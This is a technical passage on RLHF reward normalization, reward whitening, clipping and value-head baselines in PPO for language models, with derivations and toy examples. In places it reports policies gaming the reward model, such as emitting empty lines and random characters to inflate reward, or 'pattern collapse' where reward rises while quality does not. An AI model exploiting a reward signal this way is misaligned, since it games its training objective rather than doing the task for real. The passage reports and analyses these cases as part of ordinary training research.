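Evidence that normalizing before training helps is mostly anecdotal. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), the first PPO runs were highly unstable. The policy learned to write empty lines and random characters, which sharply raised both the reward and the KL divergence. Training became much more stable after the researchers normalized the reward to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at the start. But this changed both the zero and the scale, and the symptoms suggest that the scale was at least as likely to be the problem. If the raw standard deviation was above 1, dividing by it strengthened the KL penalty relative to the reward, which alone would have kept the policy closer to normal text.

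### How arbitrary the raw zero is

The table shows how much correction the reward models of Huang and colleagues need. It adds two model sizes to the 2.8B results from the opening section. The last column shows where a score of −1 would fall if nobody set a bias.

| Parameters | Mean score | Standard deviation of that mean across seeds | Standard deviation of scores within a model | Position of a score of −1 |
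|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.11 | 0.94 | 1.66 | 1.9 standard deviations below the mean |
| 2.8B | 0.93 | 2.39 | 1.36 | 1.4 below |
| 6.9B | 4.78 | 1.55 | 1.91 | 3.0 below |

Huang and colleagues report these figures for the validation set, but they don't say whether the mean covers the preferred summaries, the rejected ones or both, or whether they calculated it before setting the bias. They probably calculated it before, because means this far above zero would be odd once the reference summaries average zero. Either way, the mean follows no pattern with model size.

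The bias term in the reward model's last layer cancels in every difference of scores, so its gradient is zero and training never changes it. The overall level of the scores still drifts, because the layer's weights multiply features that all responses share, and training changes both the weights and the features. This level is easy to measure by averaging the scores of the 116,722 reference summaries in the training data, since a standard deviation of 1.9 gives a standard error of about 0.006.

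### A penalty of −1 depends on the zero

The constant's value would affect only the noise in the gradient if every response to a prompt received it, but in practice some don't. In the 2019 project, the policy's continuations had to contain a period between tokens 16 and 24, and its summaries a newline between tokens 55 and 75. Responses that failed got a fixed score of −1 instead of the reward model's score. Huang and colleagues do the same for summaries without an end token, because their reward model learns to score a response only at that token and the score is otherwise undefined. They suspect that Stiennon and colleagues did too.

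Suppose that, for some prompt, the policy writes a good finished response with probability 0.4, a poor finished one with probability 0.4, and an unfinished one with probability 0.2. One reward model scores the two finished responses 1 and 0, and another, which fits the comparisons equally well, scores them −2 and −3. This shift of 3 is ordinary between two seeds at the 2.8B size, where a standard deviation of 2.39 implies a typical difference of about 3.4.

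| | Good, finished | Poor, finished | Unfinished | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with the first zero | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Advantage | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Reward with the second zero | −2 | −3 | −1 | −2.2 |
| Advantage | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |

With the second zero, PPO trains the policy to leave its responses unfinished. A perfect value head would not help, because the advantages in the table already use the exact mean as the baseline. The shift applies only to finished responses, so it doesn't depend on the prompt alone and the cancellation proof doesn't cover it. Adding $c$ to the learned scores also multiplies the optimal odds of finishing by $e^{c/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, a shift of −3 is enough to change the optimal policy from one that almost always finishes to one that almost never does.

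If the zero is set on the starting policy's samples, a score of −1 is one standard deviation below that policy's average. About 16% of samples score lower if the scores follow a bell curve. But this holds only on average over prompts. Subtracting the global mean leaves the two toy prompts from earlier with scores of 6 and 4 for A, and −4.8 and −5.2 for B. A fixed −1 for an unfinished response is then a heavy penalty on A and a large bonus on B, where it is higher than the scores of both finished responses.

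Something like this could happen with real scores. On the Reddit post from the opening section, the untuned model's rambling output had no end token. If PPO had trained on those scores, the rule would have raised that output's score from −6.72 to −1, above the human summary at −1.66 and a supervised model's summary at −3.42.

### The value head's first errors

The constant also determines how wrong the value head is at the start. In OpenAI's 2019 code, the value head begins with all its weights at zero, so it predicts 0 for every prompt. Apart from the small KL charges, its first error at the end of a response is the entire score. If the starting policy's responses have an average score of zero, these errors also average zero. With a raw mean of 4.78 and a standard deviation of 1.91, as in the 6.9B reward models, the initial mean squared error would be about seven times what it would be with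 a mean of zero. The value head can learn a shared constant fairly easily, but until it does, the constant affects the advantages.

PPO implementations usually also subtract the batch mean from the advantages, but this removes only part of the effect of a constant offset in the reward. With a value head that predicts 0 and a $\lambda$ of 0.95, a constant $c$ in the final score adds $c$ to the advantage of the last token in a 24-token response and $0.31c$ to that of the first. The average over the response is $0.59c$. Subtracting it leaves $+0.41c$ on the last token and $-0.28c$ on the first, regardless of the quality of the text. Stiennon and colleagues initialized the value function from the reward model instead, so its initial errors were different.

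### When a response has several rewards

Adding a constant to the reward causes a different problem if it is added more than once per response. Yin and colleagues train a reward model that scores every segment of a response, where a segment is a short run of tokens that belong together. Adding $c$ to each segment's reward adds $cT$ to the total reward of a response with $T$ segments, which rewards length if $c$ is positive and penalizes it if $c$ is negative.

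They found that opening segments, often greetings, tend to get low rewards. Normalizing all segments by one global mean and standard deviation makes those rewards clearly negative, and they report that the policy then drops the greetings and becomes "impolite". They instead fit the mean and standard deviation as functions of a segment's position in the response, using 60,000 examples from the preference data.

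A 3.8-billion-parameter model was trained with each normalizer, and GPT-4o judged the results on two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate was 19.6% without normalization, 17.3% with the global statistics and 31.1% with the position-dependent ones. On Arena-Hard, the corresponding win rates were 29.9%, 31.3% and 34.0%. Global normalization therefore did about as well as no normalization. That result should not carry over to ordinary RLHF, where each response has a single score and the constant is added only once.

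### One mean for the dataset, or one reference per prompt

There are two ways to give reference outputs a mean score of zero. Stiennon and colleagues and the InstructGPT team describe shifting all scores by one constant, which leaves the differences between prompt offsets unchanged. The alternative is to subtract the score of the human response to the same prompt from each response's score, which cancels that prompt's offset exactly.

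Suppose the human reference for each toy prompt is the worse response, scoring 9 for A and −0.2 for B. Their mean score is 4.4.

| | Raw scores | Minus the mean of all references | Minus the prompt's own reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 11 and 9 | 6.6 and 4.6 | 2 and 0 |
| Prompt B | 0.2 and −0.2 | −4.2 and −4.6 | 0.4 and 0 |
| Average gradient variance | 12.5 | 6.34 | 0.13 |

The score of a prompt's own reference response is a crude baseline, because it also depends on how good that one response is. Subtracting it still removes nearly all the variance here, because the offsets are much larger than the spreads within a prompt. But it requires a human response for every training prompt. The Reddit dataset has one for each post, but InstructGPT's PPO prompts came without human labels, so its demonstrations could only set a single zero shared by all prompts.

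Rafailov and colleagues blur this distinction in their background section, where they write that earlier work normalized rewards to an expected value of zero "for all $x$". Read literally, that would be a separate constant for each prompt. Later they use the idea to explain why actor-critic methods such as PPO can be unstable. Their theory has a natural constant to subtract for each prompt, the logarithm of the denominator in the optimal policy:

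$$n(x) = \beta \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

They interpret $n(x)$ as a soft value function of the reference policy. They argue that leaving it out can give the policy gradient a high variance. A learned value function can take its place, though it may be hard to train. They describe the human-completion baselines of earlier work as essentially a one-sample Monte Carlo estimate of $n(x)$. The sum is an average over responses from the reference policy, so replacing it with a single response $y_h$ gives

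$$\beta\log e^{r(x,y_h)/\beta} = r(x,y_h),$$

which is just the score of that response.

This reading fits subtracting each prompt's own reference, but not subtracting a dataset-wide mean, which could at best estimate the average of $n(x)$ over prompts. It also assumes that human responses resemble samples from the reference policy. After supervised training on those responses, the resemblance is plausible but not exact.

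Even then the estimate is biased, because the logarithm of an average exceeds the average of the logarithms. If the reference policy picks A's two responses with equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.05, $n(x)$ is 10.97, while the one-sample estimate is either 11 or 9 and averages 10. This bias helps PPO at first, because the starting policy's mean reward is also 10. At the optimum, every response's reward minus the KL penalty is exactly $n(x)$, so $n(x)$ is the perfect baseline and the reference score is on average almost 1 too low. Rafailov and colleagues offer this as a diagnosis, and their comparisons of PPO with their own method don't isolate the effect of the baseline.

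More samples per prompt give a better estimate. For image generators, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tracks a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt, and compares this to a value baseline. This works when training returns to the same prompts many times. For language models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that subtracts the mean reward of the policy's own responses to the prompt. It presents an option in TRL, a library for this kind of training, as an implementation of that formula, but the option only adds a penalty on non-zero mean rewards to the reward model's loss. It therefore acts before PPO begins and cannot adjust as the policy changes.

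Such a penalty can still do something that a single bias cannot. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) uses a similar term, which resembles L2 regularization and pulls scores toward zero, because the distribution of scores fluctuated heavily during reward training. If the term is the sum of the squared scores of a compared pair, it splits into two parts:

$$r_1^2 + r_2^2 = \tfrac12(r_1-r_2)^2 + \tfrac12(r_1+r_2)^2.$$

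The difference term shrinks the gap between the two responses' scores, and so reduces the spread. The sum term is smallest when the two scores are opposite, so it is lower for scores of 1 and −1 on prompt A than for 11 and 9. It therefore penalizes the offset of each prompt in the comparison data separately. This moves zero toward the midpoint of the compared responses, which may be better or worse than what the policy writes. On new prompts, the size of the offset depends on how well the reward model generalizes.

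## What does whitening the rewards during training change?

A bias fixed before training can become inaccurate as the policy changes. Reward whitening recomputes the correction during PPO from the rewards of the policy's own responses, and divides by their standard deviation. This keeps the typical size of the rewards steady across reward models and throughout training. But every prompt in the batch gets the same shift and divisor, so prompt offsets remain. As a side effect, some variants also change the strength of the KL penalty, penalize the policy for every extra token, or give a good and a bad response to the same prompt identical rewards.

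### The algorithms

OpenAI's 2019 code whitens token rewards, after it has put a KL penalty on every token and the score on the last one. Huang and colleagues reproduce the function, which in pseudocode is:

```
function whiten(values, add_mean_back):
    m = mean of all values in the minibatch
    s = standard deviation of all values in the minibatch
    values = (values - m) / s
    if add_mean_back:
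        values = values + m
    return values
```

When whitening rewards, the code adds the mean back, so only the spread is standardized. (The text of the 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues describes this setting backwards, but the printed code is clear.) In the paper's worked example, nine token rewards run from 1.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1, with a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.26. After whitening, they run from 0.05 to 3.15, and the mean is still 1.6.

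The whitening function runs on each minibatch separately, and the code reshuffles the batch before every pass, so the same response can get a different reward each time PPO uses it. In the extreme case of a minibatch with two one-token responses, the higher reward always becomes the minibatch mean plus 1, and the lower becomes the mean minus 1. The worse response to prompt A therefore gets the lower reward when it is paired with A's better response, but the higher reward when it is paired with either response to B. This hardly matters with hundreds of responses per minibatch. The 2024 reproduction used one minibatch for all 512 responses, which removes the problem.

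Other variants work on the scores. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, compared two of them on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model. Reward scaling, which they took from earlier work on PPO by Engstrom and colleagues (2020), divides each reward by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum of rewards and subtracts nothing. The other variant normalizes the scores and then clips them to a range from $-\delta$ to $\delta$:

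```
# reward scaling
total = gamma * total + reward
update the running standard deviation s with total
reward = reward / s

# normalization with clipping
update the running mean m and standard deviation s with the new scores
score = clip((score - m) / s, -delta, delta)
```

PPO-max, the recipe Zheng and colleagues settled on, normalizes rewards using their mean and variance over the run so far and clips them. It then adds the KL penalty.

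Open-source libraries have used both approaches. TRL 0.8.3 contains OpenAI's token-level function, with a mask that excludes padding (filler that brings responses to a common length) from the mean and variance. Yin and colleagues cite OpenRLHF as an example of normalizing scores with statistics from a calibration set. Those statistics stay fixed during training, so this is the gain and bias described in the previous section.

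| Variant | What it rescales | Source of the statistics | Treatment of the mean | Rescales the KL penalty too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2019, TRL 0.8.3 | Token rewards | Current batch or minibatch | Subtracted, then added back | Yes |
| Reward scaling | Scores | Run so far | Left alone | No |
| PPO-max | Scores, then clipped | Run so far | Subtracted | No |
| Calibration set | Scores | Fixed before training | Subtracted | No |

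The last column matters because dividing the score but not the penalty by $\sigma$ has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$, as with the gain in the previous section. When $\sigma$ comes from the current batch, this effective coefficient changes during training. Suppose the policy settles into a narrow style and the standard deviation of its scores falls from 1.9 to 0.95. The effective coefficient then halves, and the policy may drift further from the reference policy when the differences between its responses have become small. Token-level whitening avoids this because it divides the penalty and the score by the same number.

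Statistics from the whole run change more slowly, but they lag behind the current scores. Suppose the mean score rises steadily from 0 to 3 while the standard deviation at any moment stays at 1.9. At the end, the mean over the whole run is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 2.1, because it includes the trend. The latest responses then average +0.7 after normalization instead of zero. The value head has to learn this offset, which all prompts share.

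### Offsets survive

The four scores of the toy prompts have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5.05. The table shows how each treatment affects them. Each toy response is a single token, so whitening scores and whitening token rewards are equivalent if the KL penalty is zero. The last two columns give the number of sampled responses needed, without a value head, for the standard error of the gradient to fall to the size of the gradient itself.

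| Treatment | Prompt A | Prompt B | Responses needed for A | Responses needed for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 11 and 9 | 0.2 and −0.2 | 100 | 1 |
| Divide by 5.05 | 2.18 and 1.78 | 0.04 and −0.04 | 100 | 1 |
| Subtract the mean, then divide | 1.19 and 0.79 | −0.95 and −1.03 | 25 | 625 |
| Subtract, divide, add the mean back | 6.19 and 5.79 | 4.05 and 3.97 | 916 | 10,260 |

Division alone doesn't change the noise relative to the gradient, because it shrinks the gradient and its standard deviation by the same factor. Subtracting the mean helps A and hurts B, as the global baseline did earlier. A's scores remain five times as far apart as B's (0.40 against 0.08) because both are divided by the same number.

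Adding the mean back is the worst choice here. The differences between scores shrink by a factor of five while the mean stays at 5, so the mean becomes larger relative to the differences that the policy should learn from. PPO always has a value head, which removes the extra noise this causes once it has learned the shared mean. Adding the mean back therefore depends on the value head more than plain division does, at least when the standard deviation is above 1.

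### What clipping can erase

A value head can learn an offset, but it can't restore a difference that clipping has removed. Applying different clip limits to the whitened toy scores (with the mean subtracted) gives:

| Limit $\delta$ | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 and 0.79 | −0.95 and −1.03 |
| 1 | 1 and 0.79 | −0.95 and −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.79 | −0.9 and −0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.3 | −0.3 and −0.3 |

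At a limit of 0.3, one of the settings Zheng and colleagues tried, both responses to A get a reward of 0.3 and both responses to B get −0.3. The expected gradient from the scores is therefore zero for both prompts. A perfect value head would predict these rewards, so every advantage would also be zero.

How often this happens depends on how much of the variance in scores comes from differences between prompts. If the scores are normally distributed and prompts account for half of the variance, then with $\delta=0.3$ about 45% of pairs of responses to the same prompt hit the same limit and receive identical rewards. The share falls to about 13% with $\delta=1$ and about 0.02% with $\delta=3$. These shares rise if prompts account for more of the variance.

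A lagging mean makes this problem worse. In the example where the mean score rose from 0 to 3, about two thirds of the latest responses would be at the upper limit of 0.3.

Clipping can still help because it limits how much reward a single overrated response can receive. Zheng and colleagues saw the distribution of rewards develop a long tail under plain PPO, as the policy found patterns that the reward model overrated. But clipping the normalized score most affects prompts with extreme offsets, whether or not their responses exploit the reward model. Targeting only the exploitation would require subtracting each prompt's offset before clipping.

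### Could other settings do the same job?

There is a fairly simple argument that whitening is unnecessary, because PPO already has enough adjustable parts to produce the same updates without it. Write $m$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the token rewards in a batch. Whitening with the mean added back turns each reward into

$$\tilde r_t = \frac{r_t - m}{\sigma} + m = \frac{r_t}{\sigma} + b, \qquad b = m\Big(1-\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big).$$

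With no discounting, the return from position $t$ becomes

$$\tilde G_t = \frac{G_t}{\sigma} + b\,n_t,$$

where $n_t$ is the number of tokens from position $t$ to the end. Suppose the value head learns to predict $V(s_t)/\sigma + b\,n_t$. The constants cancel and every advantage is just $1/\sigma$ times what it would have been. PPO implementations usually normalize the advantages afterwards, which removes this factor too. The same reasoning covers GAE with $\lambda$ below 1, because GAE is also a linear function of rewards and predictions.

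If scores are normalized before the KL penalty is applied, the matching run on raw scores also needs a KL coefficient of $\beta\sigma$ instead of $\beta$. The leftover constant appears once per response, and the value head can learn it.

The value head's own settings also have to change. Its loss is a squared error, so dividing the rewards by $\sigma$ multiplies the loss by $1/\sigma^2$. PPO codebases often clip the value head as well, which limits how far a prediction can usefully move from its old value during one batch, and this limit is in units of reward. The 2024 reproduction used a value-loss coefficient of 0.1 and a clip range of 0.2. For $\sigma = 0.28$, a typical value for token rewards as shown below, a whitened run with these settings corresponds to a raw run with a coefficient of 1.28 and a clip range of 0.056. (The coefficient matters less if the value network has its own weights,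 because the Adam optimizer divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient.)

Without whitening, a team would still have to find the equivalent settings. If it switched to a reward model with three times the spread, it would have to retune $\beta$ and the value clip by hand, whereas whitening adjusts for the new spread automatically. The equivalence also holds only if $m$ and $\sigma$ stay about the same from batch to batch, and it doesn't cover clipped rewards, because clipping isn't linear.

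### When responses differ in length

The weakest step is the one where the value head learns $b\,n_t$. If every response has the same length, $n_t$ depends only on the position, and the head can learn it exactly. When lengths vary, $n_t$ depends on tokens that the policy has not yet written. The head can at best learn the expected number of remaining tokens, which leaves (for $\lambda=1$)

$$\tilde A_t = \frac{A_t}{\sigma} + b\,\big(n_t - \mathbb{E}[n_t\mid s_t]\big).$$

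A response of $T$ tokens now collects an additional reward of $bT$, which changes the objective. The extra term rewards or penalizes the policy for writing more than expected, and a better value head can't remove it because it comes from the changed objective.

The following derivation estimates the size of $b$. Take responses of 50 tokens, each with a score of 2 on the last token, and ignore the KL penalties. Then

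$$m = \frac{2}{50} = 0.04, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{2^2}{50} - 0.04^2} = 0.28, \qquad b = 0.04\Big(1-\frac{1}{0.28}\Big) = -0.10.$$

Whitening divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which is small because most token rewards are zero. This multiplies the score on the last token by about 3.6. The function then restores the mean, which keeps the batch total the same, so every token's reward is lowered by 0.10 to offset the larger score.

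If the value head's estimate includes penalties for 20 more tokens, but the policy ends the response and avoids them, the final token's advantage rises by 2.06. Dividing by the factor of 3.6 converts this to 0.58 points on the reward model's original scale, so it can be compared with the score.

In the same original units, the whitened objective is equivalent to

$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \kappa\,T, \qquad \kappa = m(1-\sigma).$$

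In the example, $\kappa$ is 0.029 per token, close to the KL penalty of 0.035 for a token that the policy makes twice as likely as the reference does. Ten extra tokens add a penalty of 0.29. To offset it, the reward model would have to predict that labelers prefer the longer response at least 57% of the time. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, the same penalty divides the longer response's odds under the optimal policy by about 300. Actual runs stop well short of the optimum, but the pressure toward shorter responses is not small.

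The sign depends on the mean reward:

| Score of each response | Mean token reward $m$ | Standard deviation $\sigma$ | Constant $b$ per token | Cost of ten extra tokens, in original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.04 | 0.28 | +0.10 | −0.29 (a bonus) |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.14 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.28 | −0.10 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.56 | −0.06 | 0.35 |

This is another way in which the arbitrary zero of the reward model can affect the policy. If the bias puts the policy's average score above zero, whitening favors shorter responses, and if it puts the average below zero, whitening favors longer ones. When reference outputs set the zero and the policy overtakes them during training, the pressure should shift toward brevity. (The KL charges are part of $m$ too, so the turning point is where the average score equals the average total KL charge.)

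The constant per-token penalty comes entirely from how the function handles the mean. Dividing token rewards by $\sigma$ without subtracting the mean gives $b=0$, so there is no penalty. Subtracting the mean without adding it back increases the penalty to $m/\sigma = 0.14$ per token. Normalizing the score before placing it on the last token also avoids a per-token penalty, because the constant then appears only once, regardless of response length.

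### Padding in the code

Whether a codebase penalizes length depends on how it handles positions after the end of a response. OpenAI wrote the whitening function for a setting where length didn't vary. In the style tasks of its 2019 project, the policy always sampled 24 tokens and didn't stop at an end token, so the constant added the same total reward to every response and the equivalence argument holds.

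Summaries vary in length, and the 2024 reproduction replaces everything after the end token with padding, up to 53 positions. The function that Huang and colleagues print takes no mask, so by itself it would average over padded positions too. This barely changes the constant $b$, which is still −0.10 when a score of 2 is spread over 53 positions.

The length penalty depends on whether the padded positions keep their constant afterwards and count toward the return. If they do, the constants add up to the same total for a short summary as for a long one, so length isn't penalized. If the code sets the padded positions to zero or leaves them out, each real token lowers the return by 0.10. The printed function doesn't show which of these happened in the experiments. TRL's masked version computes the statistics over real tokens only, and if the rest of the code also ignores padding, the full penalty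 applies.

### What happened in the summarization runs

Huang and colleagues list reward whitening as optional and compared PPO with and without it across their three model sizes. With whitening, the summaries were shorter, and GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred them to the human references less often. Among summaries of similar relative length, the models did about equally well with and without whitening.

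The derivation predicts the shorter summaries if the policy's average score is positive. Learning curves and samples in the paper suggest that the trained policies did score above the references, which had a mean of zero. This doesn't prove the explanation, because the treatment of padding is uncertain and whitening also changes the scale of the value head's targets. Two further runs would help test it. One would divide the token rewards by $\sigma$ without subtracting the mean, and summaries should return to their usual length if the subtraction is responsible. The other would shift the reward model's bias until the average reward is negative, which should make whitened summaries longer.

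The lower win rate is hard to interpret because win rate generally rose with length in these experiments, and Huang and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3.5 simply favors longer summaries or whether longer summaries are better. If the judge was just penalizing brevity, whitening did little harm. But if longer summaries are better, whitening pushed the policy toward summaries that leave out useful information. The length-matched comparison only rules out a large loss of quality from causes other than length.

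Length has a similar influence on the reward. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) sorted outputs into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bucket. In every setting, the gains at equal length were substantially smaller than the overall gains. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, they made up only 2% of the total under standard PPO. An implementation detail that only shortens responses can therefore appear to make the learning algorithm worse. Any comparison of whitening methods should report response length alongside the win rate.

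### What happened in the dialogue runs

Zheng and colleagues studied stability more than final quality. Their plain PPO runs suffered from what they call pattern collapse, in which the reward kept rising and the training loss converged smoothly, but human and GPT-4 evaluations didn't improve. The collapsed models wrote longer responses, had lower perplexity (they assigned higher probability to the tokens they generated) and moved far from the reference policy. The researchers therefore tracked response length, perplexity and KL divergence as well as reward throughout training to judge each variant.

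Reward scaling made no visible difference to training, in contrast to what Engstrom and colleagues had reported. This is probably because, as in the equivalence argument, a slowly changing divisor preserves the relative sizes of the rewards, and Adam cancels much of the change in overall scale.

Normalization with clipping made training steadier. The clipping limit had little effect early on. Later, models with a wider limit changed more and reached higher rewards, but Zheng and colleagues warn that higher rewards didn't mean better responses in human evaluation. Training with the strict limit of 0.3 looked stable for a while, but the same metrics kept climbing, and they expected it to collapse too if it continued. A strict clip slows the policy's change but doesn't alter its direction, because an overrated pattern still earns more than an ordinary response. They recommend a loose clip combined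 with other constraints.

A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 had a more lasting effect and visibly corrected the later part of training. Whitening and clipping control the size of the learning signal, so they don't replace a penalty on drift.

The evidence is limited because the comparison of variants rests on training curves for one model size, on a random subset of the data, and Zheng and colleagues often stopped runs before they reached their best results. Human judges preferred PPO-max to the supervised English model on harmlessness prompts (62% to 5%) and helpfulness prompts (44% to 30%). But PPO-max also includes the KL penalty, a pre-trained critic, gradient clipping and a language-modeling loss, so we can't tell from these results what normalization contributed.

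### Statistics that depend on position

Global statistics failed most clearly with the segment-level reward model of Yin and colleagues, where only statistics that depend on position brought a clear improvement.

Their normalizer starts from the relative position $p = t/T$ of segment $t$ in a response with $T$ segments. They fit two straight lines in $\log p$:

$$\mathrm{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \log p + b_\mu, \qquad \mathrm{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \log p + b_\sigma.$$

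Normalization then subtracts $\mathrm{Mean}(p)$ from each segment's reward and divides the result by $\mathrm{Std}(p)$. At the last segment, $p=1$ and $\log p=0$, so $\mathrm{Mean}(p)$ and $\mathrm{Std}(p)$ reduce to their intercepts. An ordinary reward model scores only the complete response, so the formula reduces to a single mean and standard deviation.

Another tested version uses the statistics of final segments for every position, following the practice for ordinary reward models. The table lists it alongside the other versions, with the average length of their responses on AlpacaEval 2.0.

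| Normalizer | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected win rate | Average length in characters | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 2,446 | 29.9% |
| One mean and standard deviation for all segments | 17.3% | 2,420 | 31.3% |
| Statistics of the last segment | 20.3% | 2,551 | 29.2% |
| Position-dependent | 31.1% | 2,257 | 34.0% |

The position-dependent version produced the shortest responses of the four, so a preference for longer responses among the judges can't explain its lead. The two sets of constant statistics differ in value but gave similar results, which suggests that the problem was using one constant for all positions, not the choice of constant. With a position-dependent mean, a typical segment gets a reward near zero wherever it appears in the response, so on average the policy loses no reward by writing a greeting or adding one more ordinary segment.

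In a second experiment in the same paper, response length depended strongly on how the reward was spread over tokens. Yin and colleagues normally divide a segment's reward evenly among its tokens. When they gave every token the full reward of its segment, the average response shrank from 2,257 to 1,795 characters, and the length-corrected win rate fell to 26.3%. When they left the reward on one token and gave the rest zeros, responses grew to 2,666 characters and the win rate was 26.0%. They attributed both changes to the very negative segments that long responses tend to contain, because repeating the reward on every token multiplies the penalty for those segments, while padding with zeros dilutes it.

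These experiments used dense rewards and one 3.8-billion-parameter model, so they provide little evidence about how to whiten a single score per response. The position-dependent normalizer fits its two lines to data pooled across all prompts. It therefore subtracts the same mean from segments halfway through responses to prompts A and B, and the difference in reward level between the two prompts remains.

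## How does a value head learn the offset of each prompt?

A value head can learn a prompt's offset because its training loss depends on the offset, whereas the reward model's loss does not. The value head is trained to predict the return, which includes the offset, so its predictions are off by the full offset until the head learns it. *Poolwise* (2026), a paper on using reward models across prompts, notes that regression on ratings pulls a model's average score for each prompt toward that prompt's average rating. The value head's loss is the same kind of regression, with returns in place of ratings.

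### Regression on returns

In OpenAI's 2019 code, as Huang and colleagues document, the value head reads the prompt and the response together and makes one prediction per token. Write $V_\phi$ for a value head with weights $\phi$. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\big)^2\Big].$$

Before the first token, the state is just the prompt, and the expected loss for that prompt splits into two parts:

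$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\phi(x) - G_1)^2 \mid x\big] = \mathrm{Var}(G_1\mid x) + \big(V_\phi(x) - \mathbb{E}[G_1\mid x]\big)^2.$$

The first part is the variation among responses to the same prompt, which no prediction made before the response can reduce. The second part is zero when $V_\phi(x)$ equals the mean return, which is the policy's mean score on the prompt minus its expected KL penalty. That mean score includes the arbitrary offset $b(x)$, so the best prediction includes it too.

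For the two toy prompts, without a KL penalty, the table shows the loss and the resulting advantages for three value heads.

| Prediction | Loss on A | Loss on B | Advantages on A | Advantages on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for both prompts | 101 | 0.04 | 11 and 9 | 0.2 and −0.2 |
| 5 for both prompts | 26 | 25.04 | 6 and 4 | −4.8 and −5.2 |
| Each prompt's mean, 10 and 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 and −1 | 0.2 and −0.2 |

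A value head that has learned only the global mean still has an average loss of 25.5, 98% of which comes from the difference in level between the prompts. Large offsets therefore produce a large average gradient, which shrinks with the error and doesn't depend on the within-prompt spread. An error of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the average loss on either prompt, but it affects their advantages differently. If the prediction is 0.5 too high, the advantages on A become 0.5 and −1.5, which still have the right signs. On B they become −0.3 and −0.7, so both responses look worse than expected.

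A language model's critic is rarely trained on enough responses to one prompt to average their scores. In the summarization setup of Huang and colleagues, PPO draws a million responses to 116,722 posts, an average of fewer than nine per post. Their value clip also removes the gradient once a prediction has moved 0.2 toward its target within a batch, so if the critic learned each post separately, nine visits would move a prediction by less than 2. The critic therefore has to generalize by learning which features of a post predict its score and using those features to predict the scores of other posts. This is possible in principle because the reward model computes the offset from the prompt, and the critic is usually the same kind of network.

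The critic can keep most of what it learns about offsets, even though its target changes during training. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, explain that the reward model stays frozen while the critic has to track the returns of a changing policy. On prompt A, if the policy's probability of choosing the better response rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the correct prediction rises from 10 to 10.8. The critic learned to predict 10 at the start, so it only has to learn the additional 0.8.

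### What an unlearned offset does to the advantages

In a response of many tokens, the effect of a wrong offset depends on $\lambda$. Suppose the critic is wrong by the same amount $e$ at every position of the responses to one prompt, so that it predicts $V(s_t)+e$ instead of $V(s_t)$. With $\gamma=1$, the error cancels in every prediction error before the last one:

$$r_t + \big[V(s_{t+1})+e\big] - \big[V(s_t)+e\big] = \delta_t \qquad (t<T).$$

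At the last token there is no later prediction to cancel it, and the prediction error becomes $r_T - V(s_T) - e = \delta_T - e$. GAE gives this last term a weight of $\lambda^{T-t}$ in the advantage at position $t$, so

$$\hat A_t^{\text{wrong}} = \hat A_t - \lambda^{T-t}\,e.$$

With $\lambda=1$, every token's advantage shifts by $-e$. This is an ordinary baseline error, which adds noise but leaves the expected gradient unchanged. With $\lambda=0.95$, the shift is $-0.36e$ for a token 20 positions before the end and $-0.08e$ for one 50 positions before it.

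These smaller numbers look like an improvement, but they bias the gradient. The weight $\lambda^{T-t}$ depends on how many tokens follow, and the policy's choice of token affects that number. A token that ends the response gets the full $-e$. If another token leads to 20 more tokens, it gets only $-0.36e$. The error has therefore become a reward or penalty for stopping. (If all responses have the same length, as in OpenAI's 2019 style tasks, the weight depends only on the position and the bias disappears.)

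Suppose responses to the toy prompts have many tokens and the same mean scores as before, and the critic has learned only the global mean of 5. Then $e$ is −5 on A and 5 on B.

| Tokens still to come | Weight of the error | Added to the advantage on A | Added to the advantage on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | −5 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

On A, stopping now earns 3.2 more than writing 20 more tokens, even if the reward model would score both responses equally. That difference is larger than the gap of 2 between A's good and bad responses. On B, stopping earns 3.2 less, which is eight times the gap between its two responses. The policy would learn to write short responses on A and long ones on B for reasons unrelated to quality. This bias fades as the critic learns the offsets, unlike the length penalty from reward whitening.

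The same error also slows down its own correction. Many implementations train the critic toward the advantage plus the old prediction. With a constant error, this target equals the correct one plus

$$e\,\big(1-\lambda^{T-t}\big).$$

At $\lambda=0.95$, the target therefore contains 64% of the error 20 tokens from the end and 92% of it 50 tokens from the end. Far from the end, the critic is mostly trained to repeat its own predictions. With $\lambda=1$, the target is the actual return, which contains none of the error.

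If the error $e_t$ changes along the response, its total effect on the advantage is

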